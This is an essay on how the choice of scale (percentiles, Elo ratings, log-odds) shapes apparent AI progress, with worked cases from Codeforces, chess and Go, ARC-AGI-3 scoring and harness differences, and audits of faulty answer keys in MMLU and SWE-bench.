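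A ranking against mostly repeat candidates is clearly the wrong way to compare GPT-4 with qualified lawyers. But the dispute is about GPT-4's rank among people, and its lead over GPT-3.5 is large whichever comparison group is used. Comparing two models can't show whether progress had sped up, because it gives only one improvement, with no earlier one to measure it against.

### Programming contests

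Ratings avoid some of these problems. Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests, rates its competitors with a system similar to the one that Arpad Elo devised for chess. In chess, a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, that player's expected share of the points is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In chess, a rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. These scores again follow the logistic curve, with 174 rating points equal to one unit of log-odds. Item response theory uses the same mathematics, with questions in place of opponents.

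Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players linked by game results. The Go player Ke Jie was rated about 3,700 in 2017, according to the World Economic Forum (2017), while the highest rating any human has reached in chess is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The gap doesn't show that Ke Jie is better at Go than Carlsen is at chess.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) estimates Codeforces ratings for a series of its models. GPT-4o is a general language model, while o1-preview, o1 and o3 also learned by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering:

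| Model | Rating | Gain | Percentile | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | | 11 | |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 450 | 62 | 51 |
| o1 | 1,673 | 415 | 89 | 27 |
| o3 (early version) | 2,724 | 1,051 | 99.8 | 11 |

Measured in percentiles, each new model's gain was roughly half the previous one. Measured in ratings, the first two gains were about equal and the last was more than twice as large. Converting the percentiles to log-odds gives gains of 2.6, 1.6 and 4.1, so the last is again the largest. But this result depends heavily on the exact value of the top percentile. If it were 99 instead of 99.8, the last gain would be 2.5 instead of 4.1.

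Some of the apparent leap to o3 comes from leaving out the systems in between. OpenAI had trained o1 further on programming problems to make o1-ioi, which had a rating of 1,807. Discarding solutions that failed the public test cases raised the rating to 2,092, and a more elaborate way of choosing among many solutions raised it to 2,214. Selection alone added 407 points, nearly as much as the step from o1-preview to o1, but raised the percentile only from 93 to 98. o3 was rated 510 points higher than o1-ioi with the more elaborate selection.

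The starting point is also low for a history of the field. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2, announced in December 2023, had already reached the 85th percentile by generating up to a million candidate solutions per problem. If its percentile is comparable with OpenAI's, that corresponds to a rating of about 1,600. A chart showing only record scores would leave out o1-preview and show a small improvement with o1, followed by a large one with o1-ioi and o3.

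The ratings come from simulations of 12 contests held in late 2023 and 2024, after the end of the models' training data. Each system could submit ten solutions per problem, and OpenAI counted a problem as solved if any of them passed. Since faster solutions earn more points, the team gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. It then chose the rating that best explained o3's places in the rankings. (The formula in the paper lacks the "1 +", presumably by mistake, because two equal players would then each be certain to win.)

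A single rating also doesn't show how uneven the model's performance was. o3 solved a Codeforces problem with a difficulty rating of 2,900 in 690 of 1,162 attempts, but solved an easier one, rated 2,000, only once. OpenAI estimated that o3 would have ranked among the top 200 active competitors, though the best people still solved more problems.

OpenAI also entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. With the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points out of 600 and placed in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI later allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. A later version of o3 scored about 396 on the same problems with only 50 submissions per problem. Reporting only medals would make the progress from o1-ioi to o3 look like a jump from nothing to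 gold, even though the result with 10,000 submissions shows that o1-ioi could already produce gold-medal answers but couldn't pick them out.

### One match and fifty years of chess

Victories over champions measure progress even more coarsely than percentiles do, because a first win marks only one point in a program's gradual improvement. A chess program that started 400 rating points behind the world champion and gained 50 points a year would have an expected score against the champion of 9% at the start, 24% after four years, 50% after eight, 76% after twelve and 91% after sixteen.

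The change looks even sharper when measured by matches instead of single games. In a game without draws, a program that wins 24% of single games has a 9% chance of winning a best-of-five match, and one that wins 76% has a 91% chance. The rise from 9% to 91% takes eight years in such matches, compared with sixteen in single games. In effect, a match is a test with higher discrimination than a single game.

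IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost 4–2 to world champion Garry Kasparov in February 1996. After a major upgrade, it won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. These scores suggest that it was about 120 rating points below Kasparov in 1996 and about 60 above him in 1997, but with only six games in each match, either figure could easily be wrong by 100 points.

Over the longer record, chess programs improved at a steady pace. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by having them play thousands of games against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. Assuming a linear trend, it found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. The top rating jumped by the equivalent of four years of progress in 2008, but the association had introduced faster computers at about the same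 time as a strong new program. The average program on its list gained 120 points, so the hardware probably accounts for much of the jump.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes the record back further, to a 1957 program rated about 800, roughly the level of a human beginner. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2,902, ahead of Kasparov's 2,851, and by July 2020 the best program had reached 3,558. Ratings rose by about 43 points a year until programs passed the best human and about 47 a year afterwards, so the pace seems to have changed little at that point. AI Impacts warns that the early ratings come from unreliable sources, and the Swedish ratings, which are based on games between programs, needn't match human ones exactly. Still, an error of 400 points in the 1957 figure would change the first average by only about eight points a year.

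In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Ed Felten asks whether this straight line means linear progress. An exponential version of the rating gives exactly the same predictions, as with the latent abilities behind benchmark scores. On the exponential scale, a program that gains 50 Elo points a year doubles its rating about every 2.4 years.

Felten prefers the ordinary scale because chess officials adopted it long before the argument about AI, and the US Chess Federation uses evenly spaced classes of 200 points to sort human players. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, points out that the other scale has the advantage of a true zero, for a player who always loses, and that doubling a player's strength on it doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. Both scales are reasonable, so the chess record can't settle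 whether progress was linear or exponential. It does show that the pace hardly changed on the ordinary scale, though a reader of the 1997 headlines would have expected a change.

### AlphaGo

Go programs also improved for decades, and by 2011 one called Zen played as well as a strong amateur. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes this history both as twenty years of progress from losing to children despite a large head start to beating anyone in the world, and as six months of progress from never having won a game against a professional to beating a champion.

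The second description counts only two thresholds, and a program close to both can cross them within months. But the ratings suggest that AlphaGo was also a real departure. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* argues that other programs were already improving with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Including them would only slightly reduce the gap between AlphaGo and its predecessors. Part of that gap came from hardware, as AlphaGo's ratings differed between the versions DeepMind tested on one machine and across several.

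Ratings also rose rapidly after the famous match. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human player, and in October DeepMind revealed a version that beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. That score corresponds to a lead of 363 rating points, or about eight years of progress at the average pace of chess programs. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses this result to date superhuman play. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have won more than half.

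Her argument depends on Elo's assumption that leads add up. If B is 363 points stronger than A, and A is 363 points weaker than Ke Jie, then B and Ke Jie are equal. That assumption may fail for programs from the same family, because one program can learn to exploit another's weaknesses without improving as much against other opponents. So this 363-point lead is weaker evidence of a jump than the same lead over a wide range of players would be. Even so, AlphaGo differs from Deep Blue, whose victory came in the middle of decades of fairly regular progress.

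### How quickly AI crosses the human range

The question matters for takeoff because a fast crossing would leave little time between AI that performs like an average person and AI that outperforms everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that people occupy a narrow band on the scale of possible minds. On this view, the distance from the least able person to Einstein is small compared with the distance from a mouse to a person, even though it seems large to us. If so, AI should take a long time to reach the band and then pass through it quickly.

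AI Impacts has compared this view with the record in several fields. The figures in the table come from its chess and Go studies, from AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and, for the video game StarCraft, from a summary by AI Impacts (2020):

| Field | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
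| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur to world class | About 40 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Image recognition | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |
| *Jeopardy!* (quiz show) | Lower champion to above world champion | 2 or 3 years |

The two fast cases cover only part of the human range. The *Jeopardy!* case starts at the level of a champion, and AI Impacts suspects that the whole range would have taken at least a decade. In the image-recognition test, the task is to name the object in a photograph, with five guesses allowed. The figure for that test compares people who had practised it with people who hadn't, and programs had needed more than 14 years to match even the untrained person. When a test covers something nearly everyone can do, the human range is narrow, so a program will cross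 it quickly even at an ordinary pace of improvement.

These figures are evidence against the idea that AI always moves quickly from poor to excellent human performance. They are weaker evidence about general ability, because the best-documented cases are board games, as AI Impacts acknowledges, and each program was built for a single task.

AI Impacts also disputes the biological argument that, because human brains are very similar, only a little engineering might separate an average mind from an exceptional one. A machine usually gets worse when a random part breaks, but adding a random part seldom improves it. Similarly, harmful mutations could produce wide differences between people whether or not it is hard to design a better mind. Wide variation among people is therefore poor evidence about how long AI developers will need to cross the human range.

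Recent progress on Codeforces has also been much faster than progress in the board games. OpenAI's models gained 1,916 points in less than a year, between GPT-4o's release in May 2024 and the publication of o3's Codeforces rating in February 2025. At their average pace, chess programs would take about 45 years to gain as much. Measured from AlphaCode 2 instead, the gain is about 1,100 points in fourteen months, which is still more than 25 years of chess progress. A Codeforces point and a chess point represent the same change in the odds of winning, but not necessarily the same amount of skill or research effort, so the comparison is rough. Still, it is hard to explain the difference by the scale, because neither rating has a fixed maximum.

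### Where winning odds and skill part company

Draws are one reason to doubt that a rating point always represents the same amount of skill. Suppose two very strong chess programs play 100 games, and the stronger one wins two and draws 98. Its score is 51%, which corresponds to a lead of only 7 points, although it never lost. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that organisers of computer tournaments therefore start many games from positions that favour one side. If the stronger program now wins 40 games and draws 60, its score is 70% and its lead is 147 points, even though neither program has changed.

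Ratings can also level off because nobody can play better than perfectly. In a post for Princeton CITP, Felten imagines a player who chooses an inferior move once in a hundred moves. If a game lasts fifty moves, she makes about one mistake every two games. Against a perfect opponent, she should score at least half the points in the games without a mistake, and so at least 25% overall. A score of 25% corresponds to a rating deficit of about 190 points, so even a perfect player could be rated only that much above her.

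Felten, drawing on research by Ken Regan, estimated that perfect play would rate around 3,600 and expected progress to level off within a few years. The Swedish list's top rating in 2020 was 3,558, just below this limit, but the two figures come from different sources and may not be comparable. AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound.

Ratings can also exaggerate differences near perfection. In *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, a discussion on a forum for Go players, hyperpape imagines a perfect player that always plays the same way. Changing one of its moves into a losing one, then a second, and so on, creates a chain of players in which each always loses to the one before. If each defeat counts as a lead of at least 400 points and the game has 200 moves, the best and worst players are at least 80,000 points apart, even though each differs from its neighbour in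 only one position. No real ratings look like this, but the example shows that a huge rating gap needn't correspond to a large difference in how two players play.

The essay on y-axes makes a similar point about real chess programs. The best programs essentially never lose to people, so their odds of winning are enormous. They find moves that no human would, but much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake. Someone who thinks chess skill is more than avoiding mistakes may not want to call them thousands of times better than people.

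Winning is the purpose of chess, but most work has no opponent. Someone who hires a programmer usually wants working software, not a higher place in a contest. A model that outscored another in 999 contests out of 1,000 would lead it by about 1,200 rating points. An employer could use that result to choose which model to try first, but not to estimate how much more useful work the higher-rated model could do.

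## ARC-AGI: from near zero to near the top within months

The ARC-AGI benchmarks use puzzles meant to be new to everyone, unlike exams and contests, which rank AI against people who have prepared for them. François Chollet, an AI researcher who defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, introduced the first benchmark in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. On the newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September.

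### Three sets of puzzles

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but uses rules that combine several steps. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The score on both is the percentage of puzzles solved, and a nearly correct grid gets no credit.

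ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, which get harder as they combine what the player has learned. The public can play 25 of the games, which have 183 levels in all, according to *Schema* (2026). ARC Prize keeps back two sets of 55 games and uses one, the semi-private set, to test commercial models.

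ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. A typical person does much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

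The older benchmarks show the same gap. People average 60% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, although at least two people solved each puzzle. For ARC-AGI-1, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of 1,729 online workers, who averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. A chart that marks human performance at 100% puts the line far above the average person's score.

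### How extra moves lower the score

On ARC-AGI-3, a system that completes a level gets a score that depends on how many actions it took:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the system took, and h is the upper-median number among people who completed the level on their first try. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. The paper's formula puts the cap of 1.15 inside the square, which would allow a level score of 132%, but its text gives a maximum of 115%. The formula above is the one *VISTA* (2026) gives for the official scorer.

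| Actions compared with the human baseline | Score if it were simply h/a | Actual level score |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% |
| 3 times | 33% | 11% |
| 5 times | 20% | 4% |

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper justifies squaring the ratio of human moves to the system's moves by arguing that a score of 50% for taking twice as many moves as a human would be too generous. Squaring also makes the end of a steady improvement look dramatic. If a system completes every level but takes four times as many moves as a human, then twice as many, then the same number, its score rises from 6% to 25% to 100%.

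The score for a whole game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. In a game with six levels, the first contributes 1/21 of the score and the last 6/21. A system can't skip levels, and ARC Prize stops it once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A system that gets stuck early therefore misses the later levels, which are worth the most. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

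The formula's baseline is a middling player among those who finished, and someone who needs 50% more moves still gets 44%. *momom2's shortform*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, therefore overstates the formula's severity when it calls the result close to a binary measure of whether a system matches the best human. The scores are still nearly binary in practice, because recent models that understand a game's mechanics generally play it about as efficiently as people do, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Most of the differences between their scores must then come from how many levels they complete.

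### From March to September 2026

Three record scores on the semi-private games give very different impressions of the pace of progress, depending on the scale:

| Date | Model | Score | Log-odds | Points gained per month | Log-odds gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% | −5.3 | | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% | −0.8 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
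| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 0.5 | 24 | 1.0 |

Progress became about three times as fast after July when measured in percentage points, but the pace hardly changed in log-odds, the scale that turns a logistic curve into a straight line.

ARC Prize tested all three models on the same 55 games and scored them with the same formula, but the conditions differed. When it tested Claude Opus 4.8 around the start of June, it reworded the standard instructions to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next. In its announcement, copied in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize said it would not re-test the six earlier models because that would cost about $40,000. It also gave a testing limit of $10,000, while Astra's run cost about $26,000.

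Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers, also differed. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the testers had time to run Opus 5 only at high effort. Astra's 62.7% came at maximum effort. At high effort Astra scored 54.8%, and using that score lowers the later pace to 18 points, or 0.8 log-odds, a month. The comparison shows rapid progress on both scales but is too rough to distinguish a constant pace from a slightly falling one.

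The starting point is even less certain. If all the games had six levels, completing the first level of one game at human efficiency would add about 0.09 points to the overall score, so a score of 0.50% would equal about six such levels. According to the paper, random play can occasionally complete a first level. The first version of the paper, in March, gave the best score as 0.37%. In April ARC Prize changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median one and raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%, and the revised paper gives 0.50%. Starting from 0.37% instead would lower the starting log-odds by 0.3 and raise the early pace from 1.1 to 1.2 a month.

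Three points give only two rates of progress, and many curves fit them equally well. The even pace in log-odds disappears when the records in between are added. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.78% on 9 July:

| Period | Change in best score | Points per month | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March to 1 June | 0.50% to 1.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 June to 9 July | 1.5% to 7.78% | 5 | 1.4 |
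| 9 July to 24 July | 7.78% to 30.16% | 45 | 3.3 |
| 24 July to 3 September | 30.16% to 62.7% | 24 | 1.0 |

Progress was fastest in mid-July on either scale. A rate measured over fifteen days depends as much on two companies' release schedules as on technology, but the rate for the whole period from 1 June to 24 July was still 1.9 log-odds a month, nearly four times the spring pace. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* joked in July that anyone who extended the line on the chart would expect models to max out the benchmark by the end of the year. That turned out to be about right, though the three record scores then available didn't show whether the line would stay straight.

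Log-odds also need a justification here, because the score isn't a plain success rate. Suppose a system has the same chance q of getting through each level of a six-level game, plays as efficiently as a person when it succeeds, and stops at its first failure. Its expected score is

(q + 2q² + 3q³ + 4q⁴ + 5q⁵ + 6q⁶) / 21

| Chance of completing each level | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
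| 30% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 8.9% |
| 70% | 25% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 99% | 96% |

The three records in the first table correspond to chances per level of about 9%, 74% and just under 90%. That chance rose by 16 percentage points a month until July and by less than 12 a month afterwards. The same scores can therefore be read as a threefold acceleration, a constant pace or a moderate slowdown, depending on the measure. The log-odds of the chance per level also rise at an almost constant pace, about 0.8 a month in both periods, so they are a reasonable choice for a system that fails by getting stuck. They would be a poor choice for a system that finishes every level but wastes moves. In the example of repeated halving, the log-odds rise by 1.6 and then become infinite.

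### Two scores on the same day

ARC Prize published a second score for Astra alongside the 62.7%: 99.9%, achieved with different software around the model. The software, called a harness, passes each game frame to the model, sends the model's move back to the game, and controls what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, using features that the model's developer designed.

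In July, OpenAI had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing how the model's history was handled. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every turn from only its brief notes and a record of recent moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

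ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 36 | 3.7 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39 | 3.7 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45 | 6.7 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 60 | 4.6 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 81 | 5.4 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 62 | 4.0 |

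The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are 37 points or 6.4 log-odds apart. At the pace of the Standard scores since March, that gap would represent about six months of progress, but both scores came from the same model at the same time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

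The log-odds gap is much less precise than it looks. In the adapter, Astra scored 1.3 points higher at high effort than at maximum effort. That difference is less than one game out of 55 is worth, but it accounts for 2.7 of the 6.4 log-odds. ARC Prize's results table now lists the best score as 99.95%, and the extra 0.05 points add another 0.7 to the gap. The 36-point gap at maximum effort is still large on any scale.

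There are arguments for both harnesses. ARC Prize wants to compare models under identical conditions and thinks that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should cope with the plain interface. OpenAI replies that customers use its models with retained reasoning, so a test without it doesn't show how they perform in practice. Either harness could produce a consistent trend line, but scores from different harnesses aren't comparable. TNW admits that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness. Plotting the best scores in the published table would show a rise from 30% to 99.95% in about six weeks, or 8.4 log-odds, when the like-for-like rise was 1.4.

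There may still have been a jump, because the pace was even only on the Standard harness. With its reasoning retained, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, and Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort on the private ones, which are harder. The harnesses and games differed, but the gap is 60 points, or 4.7 log-odds, between models released eight weeks apart. That is about 2.6 log-odds a month, well above the average for the Standard scores, and it gives some support to ARC Prize's description of Astra as a "step-function change". The evidence would be stronger if ARC Prize had also run the earlier models with an adapter on the private games.

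Scores vary more widely with harnesses that people build specially for these games. The self-reported scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* include results from 5.2% to 95.3% on the public games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a test of a harness that researchers at Duke University built while looking at only three public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but stayed at 0% on a further one. A good harness can evidently bring out an ability that the original score didn't reflect, though not in every game.

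### ARC-AGI-2 slows on both scales

Some steep curves stay curved even when scores are converted to log-odds, as on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% by February 2026 (IntuitionLabs also reports this figure), and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% that July. From the first interval to the second, the pace fell from about 9 percentage points a month to 1.6, and from 0.58 log-odds a month to 0.16.

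A score near the top has little room to rise, so the slowdown in points was inevitable. The slowdown in log-odds wasn't, because log-odds have no maximum, but it could be partly an artefact if some puzzles are faulty. If the highest achievable score were 97%, the later pace would be 0.22 log-odds a month instead of 0.16, still well below the earlier pace. Later scores don't suggest a recovery. ARC Prize reports 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in September and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

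This slowdown doesn't mean the models stopped improving. The remaining puzzles may be unusually hard, or developers may have turned to other problems. The models that gained little on ARC-AGI-2 after July improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 reached 100% there in November, so the ARC-AGI-3 series can't show further improvement on any chart scale.

### What could cause a real jump

The clearest real break in the series came from a new method. In 2020, the winning program in a contest on ARC-AGI-1 solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew enormously over the next few years, but those that answered without reasoning first did poorly. The best contest entry in 2024 reached 53.5% by continuing to train during the test. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75%,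 or 88% with much more computation. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper adds that even the newest models still perform poorly when they don't reason at test time. That finding is better evidence of a break than the curve, because it compares the two approaches directly and doesn't depend on how the scores are spaced.

Spending more can also raise a score without a better model. According to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), the o3 preview scored 75% at $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $1,000. Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 75%, at $0.49 per puzzle. A chart of scores shows the two 75% results as equal, though the price had fallen by a factor of about 400. A record score can also come from a more expensive system. In December 2025, the best ordinary commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle, while a system that repeatedly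 refined its answers reached 54% at about $30.

Higher spending doesn't explain Astra's results so easily. In the Standard harness, its maximum-effort run was the cheapest of the six, and the adapter reduced the cost further. Every move costs money, and less confusion probably means fewer wasted moves.

Training aimed at the format is harder to detect. ARC Prize suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles. A model can invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the successful attempts, which could produce millions of examples. As evidence, the paper quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC puzzles do, although the prompt gave only numbers and didn't mention ARC. This suggests that the model was familiar with ARC puzzles, but doesn't show how much that raised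 its score. Such training would make a model better at these puzzles but might help little with other tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize therefore published few games and made the private ones different from them.

Similar puzzles can also make a small advance look huge, because scores climb steeply when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard. To keep its games different, ARC Prize tested whether one program could solve two games and be less than half as long as two separate solutions. If so, it treated the games as probably too similar. But games with different rules can still depend on the same skill, and a model that lacks that skill will fail nearly all of them.

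Researchers disagree about which skill that might be. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues in its subtitle that perception, rather than planning, governs ARC-AGI-3. A model receives each frame as a table of numbers and has to recognise shapes in it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper disagrees, because Opus 4.6 could play some games very well from the same numbers once it had a suitable harness. Astra's score rose from 63% to nearly 100% when the only change was to keep its earlier reasoning, which suggests that memory is at least one shared bottleneck. A single release, Opus 5, also completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

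Models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 can score very differently on ARC-AGI-3, which also suggests that the newer benchmark is steep. In ARC Prize's table, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored between 78% and 84% on ARC-AGI-2 (in DeepSeek's case, with the October version), but 5.8%, 2.6% and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in harness may explain some of this, and the two benchmarks don't measure quite the same ability, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. But if a modest difference in general ability can separate 3% from 72%, a new model could cross most of the scale in a single release without any unusual advance.

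## MMLU, SWE-bench and FrontierMath: what happens near the ceiling

Progress on ARC-AGI-2 slowed near the top of the scale even in log-odds, and faulty puzzles were one possible reason. Three better-known benchmarks show how much such faults can matter. MMLU is made up of multiple-choice exam questions, SWE-bench of bugs to fix in real software, and FrontierMath of unpublished mathematics problems. Auditors have found mistakes in all three, often in far more questions than the makers expected.

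### Running out of hard questions

Scores can level off even on a test without mistakes. Suppose a system masters one more level of difficulty every year, and a test has 60 questions at the first level, 25 at the second, 10 at the third and 5 at the fourth. The system scores 60%, 85%, 95% and 100% in successive years. Its yearly gain falls from 25 points to 10 and then 5, although it improves at a constant pace. If the question counts were reversed, it would score 5%, 15%, 40% and 100%, and its progress would seem to accelerate.

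Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why real tests tend to have too few hard questions. Only a small number of experts can write questions that the best models fail, so each new one costs more as models improve. In their model, a question's power to tell leading systems apart is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

θ is the question's difficulty, and c is the ability of the best systems. φ is highest when the two are equal and falls as they move apart. z, between 0 and 1, measures how predictable the question has become, for example because it appeared in training data. Questions that all leading models solve, or all fail, contribute almost nothing. In a test of a thousand questions, therefore, only the few dozen that some models get right and others don't may help distinguish between them. This mathematical model is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate how quickly any particular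 benchmark stops being useful for comparing AI systems.

### What a wrong answer key does

If the answer key is wrong for 7% of questions, a system that answers everything correctly scores 93%. To allow for this, an analyst can divide each score p by the ceiling c before taking log-odds, which gives ln(p / (c − p)). A rise from 90% to 92% is a gain of 0.25 in raw log-odds, but 1.12 with a ceiling of 93%, because the system's own errors have fallen from 3% of questions to 1%.

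The assumed ceiling can decide whether progress appears to have slowed at all. Take a benchmark on which the best score rose from 80% to 90% in one year and to 92% in the next:

| Assumed ceiling | Log-odds gained, 80% to 90% | Log-odds gained, 90% to 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 1.22 | 0.53 |
| 93% | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| 92.2% | 1.83 | 2.42 |

If the answer key has no errors, the pace fell by 70%. If the ceiling is 93%, it fell by about 30%, and if the ceiling is 92.2%, it rose by a third. An auditor's estimate that "7 or 8%" of the key is wrong is therefore too imprecise to show whether the pace fell or rose.

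Dividing by the ceiling has no such effect on a comparison in percentage points, because it multiplies every gain by the same factor. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rescaled scores this way in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It compared the share of models' bug fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests with the share that the software's maintainers would accept. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human-written fixes, so METR divided the models' rates by 68%. It believes that models have improved more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but calls its evidence for this merely suggestive.

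### Audits of MMLU and SWE-bench

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2025) rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer key, an unclear question or more than one right answer. In virology, the rate was 57%. The overall error rate puts the ceiling near 93.5%, or slightly higher, since a model can still match a wrong answer key by luck.

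Accounting for the ceiling changes the shape of MMLU's curve. GPT-3.5 scored 70%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and o1 scored about 92%. In raw log-odds, the first gain is 1.0 and the second is 0.6. With a ceiling of 93.5%, the gains are 1.4 and 1.6, so the second is larger. This reversal is fragile because it depends on a gap of only 1.5 points between o1's score and the estimated ceiling. MMLU scores are therefore weak evidence of either a slowdown or an acceleration.

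SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which experts selected from 1,699 by removing those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow rise, the company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task.

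They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One task's tests, for instance, work only if the solution contains a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the description covered only the third. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

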